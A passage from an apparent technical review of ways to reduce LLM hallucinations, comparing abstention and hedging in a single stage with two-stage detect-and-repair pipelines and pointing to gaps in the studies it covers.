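| 0.71 | 360 | 19 | 621 | 1.7 |
| 0.85 | 540 | 28 | 432 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | More than 712 | About 38 | About 250 | Less than 0.2 |

Published AUROCs for short factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so a model that relies only on its own confidence falls well short of the last row. This applies to models that answer from memory. A detector that compares the answer with a reliable source has information that the generator's confidence lacks, and might do better. That is probably the best general argument for a second stage, but many detectors transfer poorly to new data, which is a reason to measure the benefit before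 assuming it.

Yona and colleagues instead favour having the model give its uncertain answers and say that they are uncertain. This keeps the correct answers that abstention would discard. Whether it helps depends on what users do with hedged answers, so a comparison should count these answers separately and give them a value that the team sets in advance.

### When each design makes sense

A single-stage system is usually the better choice when the generator already makes few errors, because most of a detector's flags would be false alarms. It also suits products where people expect to read the answer as it is generated. A grounding prompt is worth trying in any system. Training requires access to the model's parameters and plenty of reliable labels. Rewards for abstaining work best on short questions with known answers.

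A pipeline has the advantage when its second stage has information the generator lacked, such as the result of recalculating a workbook or a value from a trusted database. It is also the only option for a team that rents its generator and can't train it. It suits tasks where wrong answers have serious consequences, provided the detector's precision is high enough, and tasks where someone needs to inspect and record individual errors. If the pipeline rewrites answers instead of choosing among drafts, the comparison also has to include the damage to correct answers.

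Teams can also combine the two designs, but the total gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. A generator that has learned to abstain makes fewer errors, which lowers the precision of any detector that runs after it. TruthRL's Llama was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered, which left many errors for a detector to catch, but Wei and colleagues did not add one.

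None of the studies covered here compares a generator trained in one of these ways with a full detect-and-repair pipeline on long, source-based answers, using the same base model, equal computation and human evaluators. RAG-HAT comes closest, but it allowed only one regeneration, and its trained model's small lead could be due to chance. *Features as Rewards* compared a trained generator with and without probes at answering time, but a single model did all the grading. The two comparisons at equal computation used mathematics and science questions with short answers, and open models far weaker than the current best. A team would have to run its own comparison for summaries, reports and answers drawn from company documents.
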